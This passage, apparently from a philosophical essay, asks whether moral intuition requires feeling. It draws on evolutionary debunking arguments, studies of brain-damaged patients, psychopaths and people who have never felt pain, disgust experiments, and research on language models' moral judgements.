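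Other people reach the opposite view. Someone who feels guilty about sex, for example, may think the pleasure itself is bad. Sinhababu says that guilt or disgust has overpowered what they would find by introspection. A critic can just as easily explain away Sinhababu's own finding that pleasure is good. People usually want a pleasure to continue while they are having it, and may mistake this wanting for the perception that it is good. It might help to ask the Parkinson's patients who enjoyed milkshakes while apathetic about rewards whether the pleasure seemed good to them.

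### Values shaped by natural selection

Darwin thought an animal could have a conscience that differed from a human's. If people were raised in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A woman in that society who spared her brother might later feel the same misery that other people feel after harming a brother.

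The example means that premise 4 of the staged argument describes only one possible outcome. Aversion to harming kin depends on a way of life in which sparing them helps to pass on shared genes, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had practised female infanticide. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the bees' brutality moral. She feared that human virtue would not survive if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin replied that bees had acquired these instincts for the good of their community, which she had overlooked. His reply explains why the bees have the instincts, but it doesn't establish whether the killing is right.

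Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this kind of example into an argument against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. She lists widely accepted judgements, including that a thing's promoting our survival counts in its favour, that we have reason to treat well those who have treated us well, and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. These closely match the predictions in premises 2 to 4 of the staged argument. Natural selection would favour the underlying tendencies whether or not the judgements were true, since a creature that saw kinship as a reason for harm would attack its own offspring. A realist must therefore explain how selection relates to the truth about value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

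If selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, then trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may answer that reflection works as a compass. Street replies that people use some of their values to judge others, and selection has shaped the values they judge by too.

Alternatively, selection may have favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one does better. On her "adaptive link" account, evaluative judgements connect a situation with a useful response, much as a Venus flytrap's mechanism makes it snap shut when an insect lands. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants as a result, whether or not the judgement was true. The account also explains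 why people tend to favour their own group, which many of them now think is a mistake, and why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the second answer, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking relation are all flawed. Tracking is most plausible if truths about value are truths about ordinary things that animals need to notice, such as injury and help. Street objects that a realist must still identify which ordinary facts are the evaluative ones, and can only do so using judgements that selection shaped.

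David Enoch suggested another reply in 2010, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed creatures to value what helped them survive, so on this assumption it pushed them roughly towards the truth, without anything having to detect it. A philosophical bee could use the same reasoning to defend killing her brothers, but this need not be a problem for a realist. Perhaps bees and people have grasped the same truth, that the survival of the community matters, and it requires different acts in a hive and in a village. We could check by asking the bee about a hive with honey to spare. If she still thought it her duty to kill her brothers, different circumstances would not fully explain her disagreement with us. The weakness of Enoch's reply is that it assumes survival is good, which is one of the judgements in question.

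Sinhababu also replies that introspection evolved to be accurate, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would form poor beliefs about their surroundings. He thinks our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that reliable process. Street had already considered the case of pain. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it is inclined, without reflection, to stop it. If that inclination isn't required, a patient might take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, and it would be strange to insist that the sensation itself still gave him a reason to end it. If it is required, pain is bad partly because of the creature's attitude to it, so its badness isn't independent of evaluative attitudes.

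A realist could accept the second option and say that it is enough for realism. Pain may be bad only for a creature that minds it, but if the creature minds it, nobody's opinion can stop it from being bad. Sinhababu would add that Street treats pleasure and pain as sensations plus attitudes, whereas he uses the words to mean the felt tone of the experience. On his view, the drug would have replaced one tone with another.

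Some defenders of evolutionary ethics hold that an intuition is correct for humans if it evolved, appears in every culture and still helps people survive and reproduce. The usual example is the feeling that sex between siblings is wrong, which protects people from inbreeding. But by the same standard, a conqueror who fathers hundreds of children by force does better than a nurse who has none, and hardly anyone concludes that he is the better person. Evolution can explain why people condemn incest by how the condemnation helped their ancestors, but this gives us a reason to condemn it only if we add a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to risk harming a child.

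Street's own solution is to give up realism. On the constructivist view she sketches, whether someone has a reason to do something depends on whether the judgement that she has it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by revising her judgements until they fit together. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment could still be wrong, if that belief would not survive comparison with the rest of his values. But there is no independent truth that his values must match, so their evolutionary origin doesn't make them suspect. Street says that valuing came before value. This suits the staged argument well, because its system begins by treating things as good and doesn't need moral facts to exist already.

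A drawback of this view is that if the bee's judgement would survive all her reflection, she really does have a reason to kill her brothers, and people who object can't say she has missed anything.

### Values chosen by engineers

Street says that her dilemma arises for any cause, not only evolution, that has extensively shaped a creature's values, provided that science can explain those values without mentioning independent truths about value. A programmer's choices can be such a cause. The robot whose drive includes half of its neighbour's refuses to drain that neighbour because a programmer chose that fraction.

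Unlike natural selection, an engineer can aim at moral truth. She may have chosen 0.5 after thinking hard about what robots owe each other, in which case a tracking account correctly describes what she was trying to do. But she had to rely on her own moral judgements, which selection helped to shape. Any general doubt about human values would therefore apply to the robot's intuitions too, and the engineer may have added errors of her own through haste, commercial pressure or a coding mistake.

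In some respects, though, a robot's intuitions could be less suspect than human ones. An engineer who believes that people favour relatives and insiders too much can leave those biases out, so the robot never has to overcome them. She can also explain her choices. If the robot learned that she had built in its refusal only to reduce warranty claims, it would have a specific reason to reconsider. For a realist, then, how the engineer chose the values matters more than the fact that she chose them.

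A designed robot that felt pleasure could also try Sinhababu's argument. Suppose its makers had made it enjoy polishing floors. By introspection it could learn at most that its enjoyment was good, not whether polished floors mattered. It would also need a reason to trust its introspection. Sinhababu's evolutionary reason does not apply to a machine whose makers might have trained it to report pleasure whatever it felt, if anything. In that respect, its moral knowledge would be less secure than an animal's.

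A follower of evolutionary ethics would have to call the robot's intuitions neither right nor wrong, because it has no ancestors and leaves no descendants. A constructivist would disagree, because they hold that the robot's reasons depend on its own values, even if an engineer supplied them. But on this view, if the engineer had typed −0.5 and the resulting wish to see its neighbour fail survived all the robot's reflection, the robot would have a reason to drain the battery. The people in the depot could not tell it that it was mistaken, though their own values would give them good reason to stop it.

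## Evidence from people whose feelings are altered or missing

Injuries, illnesses and rare mutations weaken or remove some people's feelings, and psychologists have compared these people's moral judgements with everyone else's. If feeling is necessary for moral intuition, people who lose feeling should lose intuitions too. Adults who lose it can show whether feeling is a constitutive prerequisite, meaning part of what a moral intuition is. Only people who lost it early or never had it can show whether it is a developmental prerequisite, meaning something people need to acquire moral intuitions.

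### Prefrontal damage in adults

Some neurological patients resemble the imaginary judge who loses her feelings at fifty. They have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that people need for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had acquired this damage as adults. Their intellect was generally intact, and patients like them can still state social and moral rules. But the six showed abnormal changes in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotion, when they saw pictures of disasters and mutilations. A psychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and found all three severely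 impaired in five of the six.

The patients read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Twenty-one involved a "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Another 11 involved an "impersonal" harm, such as diverting the boxcar towards one person, and the rest were not about morality. The patients answered the impersonal and non-moral scenarios much as 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain did. They differed on 13 of the personal scenarios, including one about smothering one's own baby to save a number of people. People in the comparison groups also disagreed with one another about all 13. The patients' odds of saying yes to these scenarios were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of saying yes, a patient's chance would be about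 54%.

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory may explain these answers. When people consider pushing the man, they have an automatic emotional reaction against it, while slower, controlled reasoning favours the utilitarian answer, the one that saves more lives. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* summarises supporting evidence that people with more working memory give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and that a distracting task slows utilitarian answers but not the others. On this theory, someone can reach the utilitarian answer either by reasoning harder or by feeling less. The patients presumably felt less. Some healthy people may also feel less, since *Cold or calculating?* found that lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex accompanied healthy people's counterintuitive utilitarian answers, and interprets this as a weaker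 emotional aversion to harming.

Six patients are very few, but later work mostly agrees. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies in which people with frontal injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes were more willing to endorse personal harm, but *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* cites studies of brain injury that found no such shift. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did. These patients were also more emotionally aroused, as measured by skin conductance. So brain damage doesn't always make people more willing to endorse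 sacrificing someone, and in both groups the answers shifted in the direction the theory predicts from the change in emotion.

The other eight personal scenarios, on which almost everyone agreed, are a problem for the constitutive claim. One was about abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected the act in all eight. A separate group of healthy people rated these scenarios as no less emotional than the 13 hard ones. If each verdict had consisted of a feeling of guilt or compassion, patients with so little of either should have got some of them wrong.

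Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they had learned explicitly. A rule against harming people forbids abandoning the baby, and nothing conflicts with it. In the smothering case, that rule conflicts with a second one, to save as many people as possible, and the patients had no strong feeling to settle the conflict. If this is correct, the patients could still make moral judgements, but some of those judgements may no longer have been intuitions. A man who thinks "parents must look after their children" and then answers "no" has made a short inference. The participants had up to 25 seconds to answer the final question, which is enough time to recall a rule.

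The wording also matters, because the question was "Would you…?" and someone can say that he would smother the baby while thinking it wrong. The result therefore counts against the claim that feeling at the time is part of every moral judgement, but leaves open whether feeling is part of every moral intuition.

### Prefrontal damage in childhood

All six patients had grown up with normal emotions, so they had decades to learn what they still knew. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes a study by Steven Anderson and colleagues of two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered the same damage in infancy and so had not grown up with normal emotions. They lacked empathy and behaved amorally, though their intellect was intact. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, as if they had never learned the rules properly.

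Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, used moral dilemmas to compare people whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood with people who had damaged the same region as adults. Those injured in childhood were unusually willing to endorse breaking moral rules for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts as often as healthy people did. The difference suggests that the region helps people acquire a moral outlook, much of which can survive later damage to the region.

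This is the best evidence that feeling is a developmental prerequisite. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which people injured earlier had milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. These findings count against the explanation that an early injury simply does more damage of every kind.

A more serious objection is that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, besides producing feelings, also helps people learn from rewards and punishments and foresee the consequences of their choices. A child who can't learn from being scolded will have trouble acquiring moral rules whether or not she feels guilty. The evidence therefore supports the view that children need working affective learning, but it doesn't show whether that learning has to be felt. Functional valence might be enough. Cases are also extremely rare, and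 an injury that damages a child's brain usually disrupts her schooling and family life too.

These people also pose a problem for the staged argument. They could be hurt and go hungry like anyone else, and they looked after their own interests, so they had what premises 1 and 2 describe. But they did not develop a normal concern for others. A defender can fairly reply that the argument was about systems that learn normally, but then the premises have to include normal social learning.

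### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and reduced guilt and empathy. Because it usually appears early in life, people with psychopathy are a natural group in which to look for those who never had the relevant feelings. They are also far more numerous than adults whose brains were damaged in infancy. The two groups may judge alike, since Taber-Thomas and colleagues found the same self-interested pattern in people with psychopathy. However, the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* notes that the two groups' brains look very different.

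In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that most people have a mechanism that makes them hold back when they see someone in distress, and that children need it to learn which acts are morally wrong. He thought psychopaths lacked it. If so, they should fail to distinguish hitting a classmate from coming to school in pyjamas when asked Turiel's questions. Blair put such questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not distinguish the two kinds of offence, and they were less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

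But they made a mistake that Blair had not predicted. They treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, wrong no matter who permitted them, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suspected that they wanted to convince their listener that they had reformed. A patient hoping for release might condemn wearing pyjamas even though he knows it doesn't matter, or because he can't tell moral rules from conventions and condemns everything to be safe.

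To get around this, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl used a test that kept participants from condemning everything. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), 109 prison inmates sorted offences into moral and conventional ones, knowing that exactly half were of each kind. Inmates with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. The paper concludes that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

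The philosopher Neil Levy finds this evidence less convincing. He argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that telling the inmates how many offences belonged in each group gave them a clue that people don't get in everyday life. Differences in intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and a clever person could work out the pattern from how other people talk. Inmates who scored higher on the part of the psychopathy checklist that measures emotional deficits also did worse. Levy thinks we should expect this if feeling helps people draw the distinction when other methods fail. A high score on the task could then show only that an inmate knew what others call wrong, like Hare's speaker who uses the word in inverted commas.

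No one can do well on the bridge and boxcar dilemmas just by counting lives. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave similar problems to psychopaths, delinquents who were not psychopaths, and healthy people. All three groups judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, although both would save lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but are not moved by it. If they are right, feeling is a prerequisite for moral motivation, and many real people are like the man who steals from the charity box while agreeing that it is wrong.

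Other laboratories have not always found normal answers. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* counts four studies in which psychopathy made no difference to decisions about dilemmas and three in which it made people more willing to sacrifice someone. Part of the conflict may come from the questions asked, as the title suggests. People with strong psychopathic traits differ more from others when asked what they would do than when asked what would be acceptable. That fits Cima's conclusion and is another reason to be careful with the "Would you…?" questions that Koenigs's patients answered.

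In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only a weak relation between psychopathy and moral judgement. This counts against the idea that psychopaths are morally blind. Its implications for the necessity claim are less clear, because many of the people in such studies have moderate psychopathic traits and fairly ordinary emotions, and no theory would lead us to expect a moderate loss of feeling to abolish moral judgement.

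The standard tasks may also miss the moral deficit in psychopathy. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, dilemmas about boxcars test whether people can apply abstract principles, not whether they see anything wrong in upsetting someone. In its community samples, people with strong psychopathic traits did judge differently from others when asked about causing distress. A bully who knows that stabbing is wrong might see nothing wrong in threatening a classmate until she cries. This would be a specific gap in moral intuition that matches the gap in feeling.

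Another study, *Beyond Trolleyology*, asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed only because they misunderstood society's standards, those traits should have correlated equally with the answers to both questions. The study reports that these people seemed to differ both in how they understood society's standards and in their own standards. "They know but don't care" is therefore too simple, because some may know less than Cima supposed, and others may know what others think and disagree.

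Age might also explain part of the conflict. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, juvenile offenders show abnormalities across a wider range of moral questions than adults with psychopathic traits do. Perhaps the adults have caught up, which would suggest that someone with little guilt or empathy can slowly acquire moral judgement by other means. Or they may have learned what to say without acquiring the judgement, and a questionnaire can't distinguish the two explanations.

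### Autism as a comparison

In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that psychopaths' amorality can't be explained, as it usually is, by their lack of empathy. Many autistic people also have trouble with empathy, since they find it hard to imagine what others are thinking and feeling, yet many of them care a great deal about doing the right thing. Some describe working out explicitly how to treat people well and holding themselves to it. Kennett concluded that moral concern depends on taking reasons seriously, as Kant thought, and that this is what psychopaths lack. She noted that they are also careless about their own future, which a lack of empathy would not explain.

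The comparison between autistic people and psychopaths works only if both groups lack the same thing, and they probably don't. An autistic woman who has difficulty with cognitive empathy may fail to notice that her colleague is miserable but be upset when she finds out, while a psychopath with little affective empathy may notice at once and not mind. The comparison is therefore compatible with the view that affective empathy is what matters. Blair also found that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional offences, as his theory predicts if they still respond to other people's distress.

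Kennett can answer that responding to others' distress doesn't explain the sense of duty that some autistic people report, which extends to promises and rules that don't prevent anyone's pain. That seems right. But someone who is distressed at having broken a promise still has feelings, and a strong wish to behave consistently may itself be an emotion. The autistic people in Kennett's examples show that moral concern is possible with little skill at reading minds, but because they have plenty of affect, they can't show that it is possible without affect.

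### People who have never felt pain

The staged argument begins with sensations such as pain, which a few people have never felt. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) describes an extremely rare condition in which people are born unable to feel pain from any cause, including burns and inflammation. People with this condition differ from patients with pain asymbolia, who may feel pain without minding it. If people learn from their own injuries what is bad about hurting others, those who have never felt pain should have trouble recognising it as bad.

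Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people born unable to feel pain with other people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions of painful situations about as highly as the controls did, and they were almost as ready to infer pain from a face. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim neither grimaced nor cried out, they gave lower pain ratings on average and were less upset than the controls. Their ratings also varied more. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy, or responsiveness to other people's emotions, rated the pain higher, whereas among the controls empathy made no measurable difference.

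*Walking a fine line*, a later brain-imaging study by the same group, reports that in both patients and controls, seeing someone in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, areas involved in the unpleasantness of pain. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas that people use to take another's perspective, but only among the patients. The patients seem to work out what the other person is going through, perhaps by drawing on their own experience of emotional pain. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, compares this to a man trying to understand menstrual pain.

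Nicolas Baumard sees these patients as a challenge to the theory that sympathy and morality rest on automatic resonance, in which seeing another's pain reactivates one's own (*Is resonance the cement of society?*, Cognition and Culture). The patients have no pain of their own to reactivate. This is a good objection to a theory that requires resonance with the same sensation. Resonance may still help, since the patients underrated injuries when the victim gave no sign of pain.

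The result is mixed for the epistemic sense of "prerequisite". MaryBot, which has read everything about pain and felt nothing, might do as well as the patients on the verbal descriptions, but some of the patients were also moved. They had felt grief, fear and humiliation, so they already knew from experience what it is like for something to be bad. The study shows that a person can recognise suffering without the particular sensation of bodily pain. Danziger did not ask whether it was wrong to cause the accidents, so we have to assume that people who recognise suffering will also condemn cruelty. Psychopaths give some reason to doubt this.

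The rats in Hernandez-Lallement's experiment mostly had to be shocked themselves before they would spare a neighbour, but the people who can't feel pain needed no such experience. People can talk, so a child who can't feel a burn can still hear her brother describe his. A machine that learned from human testimony might therefore get further towards moral intuitions without pain than a rat can.

### Adding a feeling

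Because experimenters can't safely remove a volunteer's feelings, some add one instead. In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015) used ice to cause pain and found that people in pain reported more empathy and judged more sympathetically. A second study confirmed this and suggested that pain had this effect by making people take another's perspective. However, empathy was self-reported, and two studies are few for an effect of this kind, as the history of research on disgust shows.

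Psychologists chose disgust because it does not already involve a moral judgement. People usually get angry because they think somebody has done something wrong, so it would be no surprise if angry people condemned more. Rotten food disgusts people without seeming morally wrong. If it made them condemn theft more harshly, the feeling itself must have affected their judgement. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported this kind of effect. They sprayed a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk, or showed them a revolting scene from the film *Trainspotting*. These people judged various acts more harshly than others did, though with the desk and the film this was true only of those who paid a lot of attention to their own bodies.

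Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected all the experiments of this sort they could find, 51 in total with 5,102 participants. Twenty of the experiments were unpublished. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, that would be about two points. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

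Results from small experiments vary widely, but they should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. Too many of the small published experiments had large positive effects, as would happen if disappointing results went unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate the missing results, adding ten imaginary studies to balance the set, and the average effect fell to −0.01. That figure isn't exact, because the correction relies on assumptions about why results go missing, but it leaves little reason to believe in a substantial effect. Tastes and smells produced the largest effects, but later attempts to repeat the bitter-drink experiment mostly failed. Johnson and colleagues also failed to find an effect of disgust in 2016. In 2014, three of the same researchers had repeated an experiment in which washing one's hands seemed to soften moral judgements. Their version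 had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but it found no effect.

Disgust has some connection with moral judgement. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data on more than 72,000 people and found that those who are easily disgusted also judge more harshly. The correlation was 0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral harshness, and that easily disgusted people are harsher about non-moral matters too, so some people may just react strongly to everything.

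The failure of the disgust experiments weakens Prinz's case more than it weakens the necessity claim. He needed evidence that emotions cause moral judgements, and these experiments were among the most direct he had. But a stray smell has nothing to do with theft, so people may sensibly ignore it when judging one. In one of Schnall's pilot studies, participants put their arms into disgusting slime and judged no more harshly afterwards, possibly because they knew why they felt sick. Jones said that people with genuine moral concepts would discount such a feeling. A sentimentalist can therefore hold that the relevant emotion is the one the theft itself arouses.

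Edward Royzman and colleagues came closer to testing that version. They described situations in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest, so that disgust opposed sympathy for the victim. If the stronger feeling determined the verdict, people who felt more disgust than sympathy should have said not to do it. But participants' beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance of their feelings did. Participants had time to think about these dilemmas, so their answers may reflect considered judgement more than intuition.

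### The feelings that remain

Nobody in these studies lacked feeling altogether. Koenigs's patients had normal everyday moods and could lose their tempers. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently because they got so angry. One could even see this anger as a moral intuition about unfairness that survived the damage along with feeling.

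People with psychopathy also have feelings, though they seem not to use some of them. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes experiments in which a threat made them startle more strongly as long as they were paying attention to it, but they don't appear to use such information in later decisions. Moral conflicts seem to be somewhat unpleasant for them, though less so than for others. People born unable to feel pain have the other human emotions. *Pain suffering and the self* notes that pictures of injured bodies distress them, and that pictures of an injured hand also distress people born without a hand.

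Brain damage seems unlikely to supply a purer case, in which someone lacks all feeling but can still make moral judgments. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that pain still bothered the man with extensive damage to both insulas, who had also lost most of the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides. These are three of the areas that researchers most often link to the unpleasantness of pain. Damage severe enough to end all feeling would probably also end consciousness, and with it the patient's ability to answer moral questions.

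Moral judgement survives a large loss of guilt or empathy fairly well, but this doesn't show that it would survive the loss of all feeling, just as being able to read by a tenth of the usual light doesn't mean a person can read in the dark. These cases rule out only the lost feelings as constitutive prerequisites of moral judgement, so a defender of the claim that moral judgement requires feeling can always point to a feeling these people have kept.

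## Evidence from language models

Language models seem to be a better test case than the patients and prisoners, who all kept some of their feelings. A language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, to act as an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model can continue with "justified" or "wrong" without first writing out any reasons. If that response is a moral intuition and the model feels nothing, the necessity claim is false.

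Nobody has shown whether any language model feels. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% for 2034. Asking a model doesn't help, because it learned to write from people who often mention their feelings, and it would produce similar sentences whether or not it had feelings.

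A defender of the necessity claim could insist that models do feel, but he would need evidence for this besides the verdicts themselves. He would do better to reply that the verdicts are not intuitions, or that the models got them from people who do feel.

### Agreement with people

Models often prefer the same option as people, but more strongly. In the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one group or another, people are 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than animals. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) found a gap of more than 90 points for GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave twice as much weight as people did to whether someone was obeying the law. It preferred the opposite option only on fitness, slightly favouring overweight characters where people favoured fit ones.

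Language models agree with people less when the right answer is unclear. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and sorted the answers into three groups: break the rule, keep it, or no clear preference. GPT-4o-Mini matched the human result in 13 of the 20 dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10.

People also tend to rate models' moral writing highly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who or what had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above people's. But *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* points out that the human answers came from undergraduates, and attributes the difference to style.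 A later study used a tougher comparison, with an expert ethicist. The psychologist Maximilian Maier told PsyPost that people had rated models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's, but he warned that this doesn't make the advice sounder. High ratings are also poor evidence that models have moral intuitions, since a reader can admire the advice in a book without supposing that the book finds anything wrong.

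MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of this research, describes an experiment by Kilov and colleagues (2025). Models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, and GPT-4o scored higher on four of the five skills tested. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these, several models did significantly worse than people. The standard vignettes seem to have helped the models by making it clear which facts mattered.

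This result bears on intuition because the nurse who spotted the sick baby and the woman at the corner both had to pick out what mattered for themselves. A model that judges well only after someone has pointed out the relevant facts lacks much of what makes intuition useful. However, the experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how later models would do.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

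In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models usually preferred doing nothing to acting. People have this omission bias too, but Cheung and colleagues found it stronger in the models.

A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "no" recommend the opposite action. A model with this bias might advise a nurse against reporting a colleague, but also advise her against keeping quiet about him if she asks about that instead. People did not show this bias. 404 Media reports that it may come from post-training, in which companies try to make their models behave well.

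It is hard to credit a model with the intuition that reporting the colleague is wrong if its answer depends on whether the question contains "report" or "keep quiet". The bias might hide a real evaluation, as a timid adviser's habit of saying no may hide what he thinks, but anyone who proposes this has to show that the evaluation exists.

Some changes of wording ought to affect a verdict, because they change the case. Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang's leader when that is the only way to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. In the original versions, 19 of 22 models mostly kept to the rule. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it.

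People moved in the same direction, by 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were explicit. The human survey had only 20 dilemmas, so the order of these three figures is uncertain. Most models responded most to the benefits, as one might expect of a system that registers suffering as a fact but isn't upset by it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions, responding more to suffering and family than to benefits.

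Sauter and Schirmer had switched off the features that let newer models reason at length before answering, but switching them on made only a marginal difference. The verdicts therefore don't seem to depend on written reasoning, and in that respect they resemble intuitions.

### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional language shifts models' verdicts. Their first dataset had 4,678 situations involving contested norms, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The second had 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four. For example, it is reasonable for someone to expect their boyfriend to buy dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because they cheated on him.

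GPT-5.1 then rewrote each item twice, once adding a positive emotion and once a negative one. For example, the narrator of "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder" now did so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated every version from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, entirely acceptable. The table gives the average shift on the Reddit situations. Its last column shows how often an emotion reversed the ratings in a group, putting the undeserving claims above the deserving ones. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

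| Model | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |

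Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more lenient and negative ones make them harsher. Positive emotions had this effect in six of the seven models. Negative emotions lowered the ratings of the claims about desert in all seven, but lowered the average rating of the Reddit situations in only five. They swayed the two smallest models most and hardly affected GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since Llama-3.3-70B reversed more groups than the smaller Qwen-3-30B.

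Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations for comparison. On average they became slightly more lenient with either kind of emotion, and only one showed the models' usual pattern. This sample is too small to establish how people in general respond.

None of this shows that the models felt anything. In the disgust experiments the person judging felt the emotion, but here the narrator felt it and the model only read about it. A rating can change because the narrator's emotion is information about what he did, just as a judge may learn something from a defendant's grin.

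The effect of remorse supports this explanation. Remorse made the models more lenient, as one would expect if they had learned that people forgive those who are sorry. If negative words simply put a model in a bad mood, remorse should have made it harsher, because remorse is unpleasant. Relief is pleasant, yet it could lower the ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator had expected trouble. Saim and Jiang think that the models absorbed such associations from text written by people whose own judgments were influenced by emotion. GPT-5.1's small shifts do not show that it lacks feeling, since a judge can be moved by tears and still not let them affect the sentence.

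### Emotion-like states inside a model

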